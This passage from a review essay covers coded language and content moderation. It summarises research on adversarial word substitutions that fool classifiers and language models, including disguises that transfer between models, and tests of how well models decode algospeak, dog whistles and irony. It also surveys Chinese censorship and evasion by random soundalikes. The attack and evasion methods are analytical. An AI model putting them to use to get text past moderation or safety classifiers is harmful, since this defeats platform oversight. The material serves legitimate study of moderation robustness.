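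A defence's synonym list can leave out even ordinary synonyms. When Li and colleagues attacked Ye and colleagues' defence using a different list, it classified 39.5% of IMDb reviews correctly, less than half the certified figure. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores of only 16 copies of each review instead of counting votes, which probably explains some of the drop.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended the guarantees beyond replacing words to inserting, deleting and reordering them, though only up to a limited amount of change. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported that certified methods were still hard to apply to large models. *S-GBT* (2026) introduced a new way to calculate the bounds, but researchers must still decide in advance which changes to allow.

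### Current language models

Most of these figures are for BERT and other classifiers of its generation. Large language models can label a text without special training, and their training data contains far more unusual word choices, so they should have little trouble with a sentence like "She has a fecund role."

Large language models are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a system in which language models write the altered texts, adapting them to the model under attack instead of relying on a fixed synonym list. The system caused GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024, to misclassify texts. The altered texts also worked on models that the system had not used during the attack. TextFooler's altered reviews did so much less often. If a disguise that works on one model often works on others, a writer could test it privately on a free model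 before posting, so blocking people after several failed attempts would be less effective.

Researchers also test language models on collections of texts that have already been altered. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses a collection that includes film reviews altered by TextFooler, and measures how much less accurate models are on the altered texts than on the originals. A new search against the model being tested could still find substitutions that lower its accuracy further.

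Such collections can also count a model's correct answer as an error, for example when a program has changed "riveting" to "baffling" and nobody has corrected the label. The problem persists in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which uses TextFooler and a similar program, BERT-Attack, to test language models that review scientific papers. In its sample sentences, TextFooler replaces "model" with "paragon", which is merely odd, but BERT-Attack changes "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses a technical description.

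GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their failures don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed now. The older experiments suggest that someone who tries a single near-synonym, without feedback, would probably fail against a current model, since even BERT usually classified text correctly after random substitutions.

Operators can also look for signs of substitution. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that searches for replaced words without needing access to the classifier's internals. This should work best on clumsy substitutions such as "surprisingly sappy motorbike". But people who write in a second language or use a thesaurus also choose odd words, so flagging every odd word would cause false alarms, as would flagging every respelling.

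## Tests of whether language models can read coded language

A detector that looks for odd words finds nothing in "I'm an accountant". A language model might still recover the second meaning, either because its training data explained the code or because the rest of the message makes the meaning clear. In tests, models have done this fairly well with codes that outsiders have written about, and much less well with other codes.

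### Coded posts on TikTok and Bluesky

Firoozfar and colleagues tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4, on their 2,000 labelled posts. Each model had to decide whether a post contained coded language and copy out any coded words. The researchers tried six sets of instructions, all with the same four worked examples. One set had no classification scheme, four had earlier schemes, and one had the researchers' own scheme of 11 classes.

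GPT-5.4 labelled 78.5% of the posts correctly without a scheme and 84.3% with the new one. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 82.2% to 83.2% and DeepSeek V4 from 79.8% to 82.8%. With two of the older schemes, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than with none. Simple classifiers trained on counts of words or letter sequences reached about 68%, and labelling every post as uncoded would have scored 55%.

The new scheme made GPT-5.4 flag more of everything:

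| GPT-5.4 | No scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Coded posts flagged (recall) | 60.3% | 77.2% |
| Uncoded posts flagged (false positive rate) | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Coded passages found (recall) | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Marked passages that were coded (precision) | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Recall for whole posts rose by just over a quarter, but the false positive rate rose by half. If coded posts are rare, that lowers precision by about a seventh, so an operator who can't read every alert and picks them at random would find fewer coded posts with the scheme than without it. At a false positive rate of 10%, the service that screens 10 million messages a day would get a million false alarms. The rate for everyday text is probably lower, because many of the uncoded posts in the test contain words that often serve as codes, which makes them hard to classify. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the scheme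 for early screening and warn against automatic enforcement.

GPT-5.4 still had the most trouble with ordinary words that have a second meaning. With the new scheme, it flagged 94% of posts with respellings but only 71% of those with a reassigned word such as "accountant", the lowest figure for any class. It flagged 95% of posts with ciphers, up from 59%, but copied out only 45% of the ciphers, so a reviewer would often receive an alert without the passage that explains it.

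### Hidden complaints in Chinese

The models missed far more codes in Chinese. Firoozfar and colleagues took 800 of the Google Maps reviews that Wan and colleagues had labelled, about half of which were coded, and applied the same scheme without adapting it to Chinese.

| Model | Coded reviews flagged, no scheme | Coded reviews flagged, new scheme | Uncoded reviews flagged, no scheme | Uncoded reviews flagged, new scheme |
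|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 41.6% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 78.6% | 10.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 11.5% | 25.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, classifying 80.7% of the reviews correctly under the new scheme, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4. But half of these reviews were coded, whereas Wan and colleagues found codes in only 0.35% of the reviews in their pilot study. At that rate, about one in 20 of GPT-5.4's alerts would be correct, compared with one in 63 of Sonnet's. Sonnet finds nearly twice as many codes, so it is the better choice for an operator with plenty of staff to check alerts, but GPT-5.4 is better if they are overloaded. These estimates are rough because GPT-5.4's false alarm rate is based on only 11 wrongly flagged reviews out of 408 uncoded ones.

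### What disguise costs the writer

Models that can read respellings push writers towards heavier disguises, which also lose them readers. Fillies and colleagues describe this trade-off with two falling curves. If *d* is the amount of alteration, the share of readers who still understand the message is roughly

U(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*a*(*d* − *m*))).

Here *m* is the level at which half the readers no longer understand the message, and *a* sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance of detection, D(*d*), follows a curve of the same shape with its own values for *a* and *m*. Readers who share a background with the writer have a higher *m*, so friends can understand a message that would confuse strangers.

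A writer who wants to reach the public chooses the *d* that maximises U(*d*) × (1 − D(*d*)), which is the share of readers who understand the message multiplied by the chance that it gets past the detector. In an invented example, *d* is the number of altered words, *a* is 1 for both curves, and *m* is 4 for readers and 2 for the detector:

| Altered words | Readers who understand | Chance of detection | Share of readers reached |
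|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 26% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 44% |
| 5 | 27% | 5% | 26% |

The writer does best with three altered words. Fillies and colleagues expect writers to stay just below a limit they call "Majority Understandable Modulation", which is four altered words here. For a single text, the limit is the lowest level of alteration at which understanding drops below half, and they average this over many texts.

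That expectation depends on the detector failing at fewer altered words than readers do. If the operator improves the detector until its *m* is also 4, the writer reaches at most 25% of readers. If its *m* rises to 6, the writer's best choice is to alter five words, which most readers can't follow, and the writer reaches 7%. An imperfect detector can therefore greatly reduce the audience of someone who is addressing the public. It has much less effect on a small group that has agreed on its codes, because those readers understand the message however many words are altered.

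### A test with models as the readers

To test the two curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 false claims about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long. GPT-4o picked the six words in each claim that most strongly marked it as misinformation. A researcher then altered one to five of those words with each of the seven methods in Fillies and Paschke's scheme, producing 700 sentences. Seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. The same models also tried to restore the altered words, and the researchers used their success as a proxy for human understanding.

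Code words hid the meaning with the fewest substitutions. When a sentence contained one code word, GPT-4o mini restored the original only 40% of the time. Across the seven models, the fitted curves for understanding fell below 50% at 0.5 to 1.2 code words, and those for detection at 1.7 to 3.7. Respellings with digits and symbols hid very little. Even with five in a sentence, GPT-4o mini flagged more than 80% of the claims.

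Those code words were a poor choice for the writer because they obscured the meaning before they stopped models from flagging the text. A model can flag a claim about masks from the words around the code without knowing what the code stands for. But the models had to guess each code word on first sight, while people who use a code have usually seen it before.

The more serious weakness is that no people took part. A test that uses the same models as readers and as detectors can't measure the difference between what people understand and what software catches. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people recognised most of the harmful messages while moderation systems caught almost none, which suggests that the difference can be very large.

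Some of the numbers are also questionable. The paper gives two code-word thresholds for detection by GPT-4o mini, 2.7 in the detailed results and 3.7 in the comparison of models. The lower figure fits better with the paper's finding that 80% of sentences escaped detection with four code words. For respellings, the fitted curve has GPT-4o losing the meaning at −0.95 altered words, which is impossible. The general pattern is more reliable. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and understanding fell significantly in 33.

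### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most listeners and a second meaning for a particular group. "Cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to most people, but some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish". The speaker can claim to have intended the ordinary meaning. Dog whistles are harder for human reviewers to spot than algospeak, because the speaker wants to hide the second meaning from most people as well as from software.

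Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from American politics. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, what each one meant, using 12 prompts. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined dog whistles nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% when the prompt did both. For 80.3% of the terms, at least one prompt produced the right answer, so GPT-3 had learned most of the meanings but often didn't give them. A monitoring program's situation is closer to the prompts with no definition or hint, because nobody tells it in advance which words have a secret meaning.

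Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles. Over many attempts, it produced 69.4% of the glossary's terms from formal politics but only 12.9% of those from the internet. The researchers suspect that the model may simply have memorised articles exposing particular terms. Journalists write more about senators' speeches than about forum slang, which would explain the gap.

In a third test, Mendelsohn and colleagues put dog whistles into 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck. Perspective rated the sentences as less toxic, on average, when they used these coded insults instead of the group's ordinary name.

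In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) compared newer models with people on 100 sentences from Reddit and the US Congress. Half of the sentences contained a dog whistle, and a quarter used a listed term innocently. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from 62 paid online workers and from two models that received no worked examples.

| Task | Online workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
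|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Which words are they? | 49.0 | 59.8 | 69.7 |
| What do they mean? | 47.3 | 54.6 | 66.7 |

Both models beat the workers at every task, even though the workers could choose terms and definitions from a list of options. The earlier calculations assumed that reviewers recognise every target they see. If reviewers are no better than these workers, they will dismiss many real alerts. The models scored lower on the second and third tasks, so some of their correct alerts were based on the wrong words. Kruk and colleagues noticed that models sometimes picked out language that was provocative but not coded.

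An easier task is to give the model a term and its hidden meaning, then ask which of ten sentences use it that way. GPT-4 did this best. Kruk and colleagues repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that stayed the same, which gave them 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and Congress. An operator could use the same method to add a common word such as "accountant" to a keyword filter and discard most of the harmless matches, but only if someone has already discovered the code.

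### Codes that nobody has listed

Finding coded terms that a program has not been given is much harder. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave programs a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and tested whether they could find the rest. The older methods mostly look for words that appear in similar contexts. In the most realistic collection, which contained 7 million tweets, the best of these methods found 1.5% of the missing terms, and 3% of its suggestions were right.

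The researchers' own program first looked for posts similar in meaning to those with known dog whistles, then had a small language model list any coded terms in them. With Llama 3.1 8B, it found 60% of the missing terms, but fewer than one in 100 of its suggestions were on the list. In a more cautious version, 10% of the suggestions were on the list, but the program found 1.5% of the missing terms.

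A precision of 1% would be far too low for a queue of messages, but it is easier to tolerate in a list of suggested words, because a reviewer has to judge each word only once. Some suggestions counted as wrong may also have been real dog whistles missing from the glossary. But the test probably overstated how well the program works. One tweet in seven contained a listed term, far more than in ordinary traffic, and the published glossary may have been in the language models' training data. Even so, the models tended to miss newer terms.

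Once someone has noticed a coded word, a model can often work out its meaning from a few examples of its use. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, a misogynistic forum for "incels" (involuntary celibates) and the white supremacist site Stormfront. They asked the model Llama 3.3 to define 300 terms from each forum, and specialists judged the answers. For the incel forum, 44.7% of the definitions were right when the model was given only the term and a general description of in-group language. The share rose to 90.3% when the model was also given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term.

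For Stormfront, the figure reached only 73.5% with ten posts. De Kock and colleagues think this is because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which readers often can't work out from context. Examples can also mislead. The forum users had given one military term a second meaning, but all ten posts the model saw were about actual helicopters.

In the same study, examples didn't solve the problem of false alarms. When models had to decide whether a word belonged to a forum's special vocabulary, seeing posts from the forum led most of them to catch more of the real terms but also to wrongly pick out more ordinary words. The researchers suggest that the models treated a word's appearance in the forum as evidence that it was special.

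### Praise that means criticism

Irony can hide an opinion without any code word. A classifier that adds up word scores counts "great" as strong praise, even in "Great, the bus has left without me." Chinese writers have used ironic praise as protest, which is a problem for anyone using sentiment scores to measure public anger.

Instructions also make a large difference to how well models detect irony. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026) tested two small models from 2024 on tweets that people had labelled as ironic or not. Telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to reason step by step improved its irony detection by up to 46%, whereas GPT-4o mini benefited most from worked examples. An operator would have to find the best instructions for each model, and step-by-step reasoning makes every message more expensive to process.

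The strongest models still make many mistakes when irony is subtle. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) tests models on 1,592 questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama whose characters are often polite to people they want to harm. The questions cover what a speaker intends, whether the words match the emotion, and how each listener takes the remark. The correct answers come from expert commentary on the series. Of 34 models, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 73.48% overall and 58.37% on the listeners' reactions.

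Palace intrigue is harder to interpret than a sarcastic restaurant review, so these scores probably understate how well GPT-6 Astra would do on everyday posts. The weakness with listeners still matters for monitoring, because whether a compliment is an insult can depend on who receives it and their history with the speaker, and a program that screens one message at a time has no access to either.

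Sometimes people don't agree on the right answer either. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) compares how models classify formal text, social media-style text, and text in an ironic style called *yinyang* in Chinese. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.911 for the formal text and 0.824 for the social media style, but only 0.299 for the ironic text. On a sample of ironic items, the measured error rate of five models was 28.3% when the researchers' own decisions counted as correct and 52.4% when the majority vote did. With that much disagreement, an operator can't tell how much of the error a better model would remove, and two reviewers would often reach different decisions about the same alert.

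### Known codes, local codes and the cost of screening

These results support two different views of how much trouble coded language still causes. The optimistic view is that models already catch most of it. They easily beat word counts and spotted dog whistles better than paid workers did, and Llama 3.3 defined nine in ten terms from one forum when given ten example posts. Except for GPT-6 Astra, the models tested are also weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which have probably learned many more codes.

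A pessimistic reading is that the tests mostly use codes researchers had already found, and that models do less well when a term is recent, local or little discussed. GPT-3 listed far fewer dog whistles from the internet than from formal politics, and Sasse and colleagues' program tended to miss newer ones. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the coded Chinese reviews, even with the new scheme.

Both views are right about different codes. More capable models should keep getting better at codes that people have explained somewhere, and at messages whose literal meaning makes no sense. A good model would probably guess that "The referee is an umbrella" is an insult, even if it had never seen the code. But if a few friends agree that "I left an umbrella on the bus" means something else, the literal sentence still makes sense, and no model can recover the hidden meaning from it without the rest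 of the conversation or information about the people involved.

Cost also limits how an operator can use a good model. Suppose each message and its instructions total 2,000 tokens, and the operator pays $1 per million tokens. Screening 10 million messages a day would then cost $20,000 a day. If a human review costs $1, the same money would pay for 20,000 more reviews a day. In the earlier example, reviewers could then read every alert under the medium setting and find 80 targets a day instead of 57. These prices are invented, and a smaller model or shorter instructions would change the result, but the large model is worth using only if it does better than the reviewers the operator could hire with the same money.

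Filtering posts first with an inexpensive classifier reduces costs, but the classifier can miss coded language. Sasse and colleagues used small models because large ones need expensive hardware, and one version of their program used a hate speech classifier to decide which posts to examine. That version did about as well as one that used a language model for that step, but on one of the collections it mainly found open slurs and missed subtler terms that an older method found.

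An operator could instead run the large model on a random 1% of messages, for $200 a day, to look for new codes, then add the useful ones to a cheaper filter. A code used in 2,000 messages a day would appear in the daily sample about 20 times. A code that ten people each use once a day would appear about once every ten days, and the model would still have to recognise it.

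## Field studies of Chinese censorship

Field studies can show what happens to a disguised post after a program misses it, on platforms where human censors also read and delete posts. Laboratory tests can measure only whether the program misses it. China provides the best field evidence, for practical reasons. Its government holds companies responsible for what their users post, so each company runs its own filters and employs its own censors. Some companies have put their keyword lists inside their apps, where researchers can extract them. Censors also remove many posts after publication, so anyone can record when a post disappears by repeatedly reloading the page.

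### What the lists contain

Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, extracted 17,547 different keywords from four Chinese apps for broadcasting karaoke and other live video. The longest list, from YY, had more than 13,000 entries, while GuaGua's had 58. If a YY user typed a word from the longest list, the app silently dropped the message and sent a server the account numbers of the sender and the recipient, the keyword and the full text.

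The companies' lists had little in common, which suggests that the government gives general directions and leaves the details to each company. Only GuaGua's list closely matched another, a list from about 2004 in an older chat program that GuaGua's founders had worked on. GuaGua had added only one keyword since then and its app downloaded no updates, so it could catch almost none of the coded words invented since.

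Other lists did include disguises, such as soundalikes of Xi Jinping's name and the nickname "Steamed Bun Xi", which refers to a photo of him ordering lunch at a bun shop. More than 90% of YY's 2,535 keywords about particular events referred to the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, presumably because people had found so many ways to mention them.

Some rules were crude. If a message on the app 9158 contained six or more English letters, the app replaced all of them with asterisks. The company may have wanted to block web addresses, but the rule also made it impossible to chat in English. Three of the apps blocked the names of rival apps, so a word's presence on a Chinese list doesn't prove that the government wanted it there.

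Companies kept revising their lists. YY changed its longest one 21 times between February and May 2015. In April it added the names of Chinese Christian songs to another list, then removed them a week later. *Harmonized Histories?* (2016), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, followed three of the apps for longer and found that companies often added words in response to current events. By October 2016 the researchers had collected 19,464 keywords, according to the Open Technology Fund. Citizen Lab's *An analysis of censorship in Chinese open source projects* (2018) reports a much larger collection of more than 1,000 lists, with over 200,000 different keywords, that programmers had left in public code on the website GitHub.

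A rule can also require several keywords together. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) reports more than 60,000 rules on eight search platforms, many of which work this way. A rule such as "Xi + Jinping + gif" affects only searches that contain all three strings. An operator could list a common word like "accountant" with fewer false alarms by requiring a second word that tends to appear when people use the first as code.

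Even so, filters still caught innocent words that contained banned ones (the Scunthorpe problem). In 2022 a journalist noticed that Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, was restricting searches for "potato". Knockel and colleagues found that the English word was restricted because it begins with "pot", which is slang for marijuana. The restriction had seemed to be about the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato" and who had just argued publicly with Xi.

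They also found that the length of a list is a poor measure of how much it blocks. The Chinese search engine Baidu had more rules than Microsoft's Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results.

### How quickly posts disappear

For *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), Zhu, Phipps and colleagues checked the pages of about 3,500 Weibo users every minute for seven weeks in 2012. When a post vanished, they requested it again and looked at the error message. "Permission denied" meant that Weibo had removed the post, since posts deleted by users themselves produced a different message.

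Zhu and colleagues deliberately tracked Weibo users who had already lost several posts, so their figures don't describe Weibo as a whole. Nearly 30% of the removals they recorded came within half an hour of posting, and more than 90% within a day. The users with the most removals also tended to lose posts fastest. Censors may have been reading those users' posts first, although the users may also have had vocabulary or subjects in common that were easy to spot.

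The late removals reveal more about coded language. Some users wrote "Celestial Empire", an old name for China, with the first character replaced by a lookalike that seems to contain the word "bastard". Weibo removed a few posts with this term on most days, but on 22 August it removed 14 within several minutes, some of them weeks old. Zhu and colleagues think a censor had just discovered the term and ordered its removal everywhere. On another night, 44 posts containing "37 people" disappeared between 3:25 and 3:30 in the morning. They came from different users and had no picture or earlier post in common, so a keyword search is the only plausible explanation.

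A censor who misses a coded word can go back later and delete the posts that used it. This still helps the censor, who mainly wants to limit how many people see a post, although most of its readers may already have seen it. Late detection is little use to police looking for a threat, since the attack may already have happened.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how many people Weibo would need to read every post without automation. The site received about 70,000 posts a minute. If a fast worker could read 50 a minute, Weibo would need 1,400 people at a time, or 4,200 across three shifts. They thought such a workforce would be expensive and make many mistakes, and concluded that Weibo must rely heavily on software.

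### What automatic review adds

A study of removed posts can't include those that a filter stopped before publication. To study those too, King, Pan and Roberts wrote 1,200 posts for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014) and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites between April and July 2013. Some were about protests and other events that might draw crowds, and others were about news such as a rental tax. Within each subject, some posts supported the government and some criticised it. The researchers randomly assigned posts to accounts, so differences between sites or users should not explain the results.

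Posts about events with the potential for collective action were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference.

Sixty-six of the 100 sites automatically held at least some posts until a censor had read them. They held 40% of all the posts the researchers submitted, and 63% of those, or a quarter of the total, never appeared. But automatic review did almost nothing to single out posts about collective action, which the censors most wanted to block. It accounted for only 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 1.6) of the difference in censorship rates between those posts and others. Human censors accounted for nearly all of the rest.

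Automatic review held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. King and colleagues compared the words in held and unheld posts to find out why. The words most typical of held posts included "government", "masses", "law" and "corruption", and supporters of a new anti-corruption policy used "corruption" more often than its critics did. Their reconstruction of the filter's keywords seems sound, because a software company's keyword list from April 2013 included all the typical words except those about later events.

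The experiment may make keyword filters look worse than they are. To keep the groups comparable, King and colleagues used the same keywords in the posts about collective action and the posts about other news, and a keyword filter cannot separate texts by words they share. In ordinary posts, people writing about a riot and people writing about a tax probably share fewer keywords, so a filter would do somewhat better.

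Government sites held back a larger share of posts than private sites did. King and colleagues argue that this is because a government employee can lose their job for letting a call to protest through, while a private site needs posts to attract users. Like the banks in Takáts's model, government sites face penalties for misses but not for false alarms.

King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China, open only to themselves, and asked their software supplier how to comply with the rules. The supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers used that ratio to estimate that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting government censors.

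Knockel and colleagues dispute the finding that censors tolerate criticism. The video apps' keyword lists include insults such as "Communist gangsters" and even the plain name of the Communist Party, and blocking those words stops criticism even when nobody is organising a protest. Both results could be true if companies censor differently. King and colleagues measured which posts survived on blogs and similar sites, averaged across 100 sites, while the keyword lists came from live chat, where a message is of little use if a censor approves it a day later.

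### Random soundalikes on Weibo

If human censors make most of the decisions, a writer who gets past the keyword filter may gain only time. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tested how much time a writer could gain in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015). Chinese writers had long used soundalikes such as "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonise", slang for censorship. Censors can add any soundalike that becomes common to the filter, so the researchers wrote a program that chose a different one at random each time. The program also favoured common characters, so that a filter listing the soundalikes would catch many innocent posts.

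The researchers took 4,441 posts that Weibo had censored and identified 422 likely keywords, terms that were much more typical of these posts than of ordinary ones. They then submitted 608 of the censored posts twice from new accounts, once in the original wording and once with soundalikes in place of the keywords. For 48 hours, they checked every minute which posts were still visible.

| | Original wording | With soundalikes |
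|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed open | 31 | 177 |
| Gone for other reasons, such as a closed account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Among posts that Weibo removed while the account stayed open, those with soundalikes lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. But by the end of the two days, 239 of the published posts with soundalikes were gone, compared with 226 originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The soundalikes seem to have kept some posts up a few hours longer, during which other people could read and share them.

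The threefold difference is uncertain because the average for the originals comes from only 31 posts. That average leaves out the 195 that disappeared in other ways, and including them could raise or lower it. Weibo also removed far more of the posts with soundalikes individually, but perhaps partly because fewer of their accounts had been closed.

The test is also weak evidence about keyword filters. Weibo refused only seven of the originals and ten of the altered posts at submission, so its list of words to block outright can have included few of the 422 supposed keywords. Weibo had previously censored all 608 originals, but more than half survived when posted again. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest this was because many of the posts were about old news and the new accounts had no followers.

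In the reader test, 22 paid Chinese speakers read the altered posts, with three readers for each post. At least two of the three reported no difficulty with 605 of the 608 posts. But people worked out every original keyword in only 30% of the readings, and at least half of the keywords in 60%. Readers could evidently follow a post, or thought they could, without recovering every keyword.

The paid readers learned from the instructions that some words had been replaced by soundalikes, which real readers would have to notice for themselves. But the paid readers were also reading old posts by strangers. People who follow the writer and know the news should find the words easier to guess.

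### The price of blocking every soundalike

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated how many innocent posts Weibo would catch if it filtered for the soundalikes. They searched about 11.7 million ordinary posts and found an average of 5,510 matches per keyword. Weibo had about 100 million posts a day, so that rate implies 47,000 innocent matches per keyword per day. For 422 keywords, the total is nearly 20 million, or a fifth of all posts.

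Blocking that many harmless posts would ruin the service, so they assumed that Weibo would have people check the matches. At 50 posts a minute, one person would need 15 hours and 40 minutes to check 47,000 posts. Checking the matches for all 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, enough work for more than 800 people on eight-hour shifts.

The multiplication is correct, but several of the inputs are doubtful:

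- The reading speed comes from Zhu and colleagues, who merely supposed it for the sake of argument. It allows 1.2 seconds per post. At five posts a minute, each keyword would need 157 hours of reading a day.
- The figure of 47,000 may be for one soundalike instead of all those for a keyword. The published procedure counts the posts that match any of a keyword's soundalikes, usually 20, and then divides by their number. If the researchers followed it, blocking all 20 would catch about 940,000 innocent posts a day.
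- Adding up the keywords counts some posts more than once. With 940,000 matches for each of 422 keywords, the total would be almost 400 million on a site with 100 million posts, so many posts would have to match several keywords.
- The search looked for characters in sequence, and written Chinese has no spaces between words. Many of the soundalikes mean nothing, so a good share of the matches probably came from the end of one word and the start of the next. A program that first divided the text into words could discard some of these.

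The first two points would raise the 15-hour estimate and the last two would lower it, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Either way, a censor with a fixed number of reviewers would usually do better to leave the soundalikes off the list, because they produce so many false alarms. At 47,000 false alarms a day, about 475 people would have to use the disguise for that keyword daily for even 1% of the matches to be real.

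But Weibo didn't have to list the soundalikes. In the posting test, 239 altered posts disappeared within two days, and Weibo is very unlikely to have blocked thousands of random soundalikes in advance. Its censors could read posts from suspicious accounts first, or search for a soundalike once someone had noticed it. The 15-hour figure is for the most thorough defence, which Weibo had little reason to use.

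The estimate also assumes that Weibo would want to spare innocent posts. A private company wants this to some extent because it needs its users. The people running the government sites in King and colleagues' study seem to have cared less. A censor willing to delete harmless posts unread has no review queue to overload, and the false alarms harm the users instead.

### Praise as protest

In November 2022 a fire killed people in the city of Urumqi. Many suspected that COVID-19 restrictions had kept the victims from getting out, which the government denied. Protests followed in several cities. Kuwait Times' *Wordplay blank signs music how China is protesting zero covid* reports that after the authorities had blocked the more obvious keywords and place names, posts that just repeated words of approval spread across Weibo and the messaging service WeChat. Some read "good good good". *China's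 creative acts of protest* describes walls of text made up of the characters for "yes", "good" and "correct".

VADER, the English program described earlier, would wrongly score such a post as strongly positive. The words in "good good good" add up to 5.7, which gives a final score of 0.83. More of these posts would make the public look happier. Suppose 60 of 100 posts about the lockdown are complaints and 40 are praise. If half of the complainers switch to "good good good" without changing their minds, the program counts 30 complaints and 70 posts of praise.

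A keyword filter is not much help either. Listing "good" would flag a large share of what people write, and even "good good good" is something a happy person might type. But the protest was vulnerable because so many people joined in at once. A program can easily detect a sudden surge of nearly identical posts without analyzing what they mean, and a censor can then look into the reason. King and colleagues describe Chinese censorship of protests in much this way: censors notice a burst of posts on a subject, identify the event behind it, and remove posts on both sides if the event could bring people onto the streets.

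By the Monday after the weekend's protests, censors had removed many of the early posts, though similar ones kept appearing, Kuwait Times reports. In *Chinese users work to save protest content against massive censorship*, Soo (2022) quotes the political scientist Han Rongbin, who thought that the number of angry users and their methods of evasion had briefly overwhelmed the censors. Han said censors need time to study events before they can add them to their work. People posted pictures of blank sheets of paper, which contain no text to match, and wrote "banana peel", which in Chinese has the same initials as Xi's name.

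This is expert opinion, and nobody has published a count of how many such posts got through or how long they stayed up. It fits the idea of overload, since the number of posts jumped just as reviewers had to learn several new codes. Still, the censors hid the protests from many people. One woman in Beijing told Soo that she saw nothing about them on WeChat and learned of them only when she got around the national firewall to open Instagram.

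### Language models as censors

When Knockel and colleagues studied the search platforms in 2023, they had never seen a trained classifier make political censorship decisions in real time. They thought this was probably because such a system would need very few false positives and a detailed, daily understanding of what was politically sensitive. However, a policy analyst who had worked for Chinese internet companies told Soo in 2022 that platforms moderated posts with a mix of people and AI.

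In March 2025 journalists reported on a leaked dataset of about 300 gigabytes meant to teach a language model to find sensitive posts. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) reports that it contained 133,000 examples on subjects including corruption, military matters, labour disputes, Taiwanese politics and political satire. *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) adds that the data sorted content into 38 categories and included instructions for the model to classify and rank it. The ranking would let reviewers start with the worst posts.

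The leak is good evidence that somebody was building such a system, but not that a platform was using it on live posts or that it worked well. The motive is clear enough, since tens of thousands of people work in China's "public opinion monitoring" industry and, as Global Voices notes, their manual methods struggled to keep up with the volume of posts.

A language model changes the 2015 estimate in several ways, starting with the cost of reading. At the invented price used earlier, a fifth of a cent per message, a model would read one keyword's 47,000 matches for $94. A reviewer who earns $6 an hour and reads 50 posts a minute would cost the same. At a more believable five posts a minute, reviewers would cost $940. Using a model also avoids recruitment and night shifts.

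Reviewers would still have to check the model's alerts. If GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 2.7% of the 47,000 innocent matches, the same rate as for uncoded Chinese reviews, about 1,270 would remain. Reading them at five a minute would take a little over four hours instead of 157. The model would probably miss fewer random soundalikes than coded reviews, because the wrong characters make a sentence look odd and the rest of the post usually reveals the subject.

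A model could also work without the list of soundalikes, because it can detect a report of a protest from the words that the writer left unchanged. But it would then have to process every post, not just those that match the list. For 100 million posts a day, that would cost $200,000 at the same invented price, and a false positive rate of 2.7% would produce 2.7 million false alarms. A censor would have to accept those mistaken deletions, find a much more accurate model, or go back to filtering posts before the model processes them.

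Keeping a filter's knowledge current from day to day is easier than it was in 2023, because an operator can give a language model new instructions within minutes, without collecting examples and retraining it. But somebody still has to work out what the instructions should be. In November 2022, for example, a censor would first have had to realise that people were writing "good good good" as a complaint.

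## Interviews and caption data on how platform users change their words

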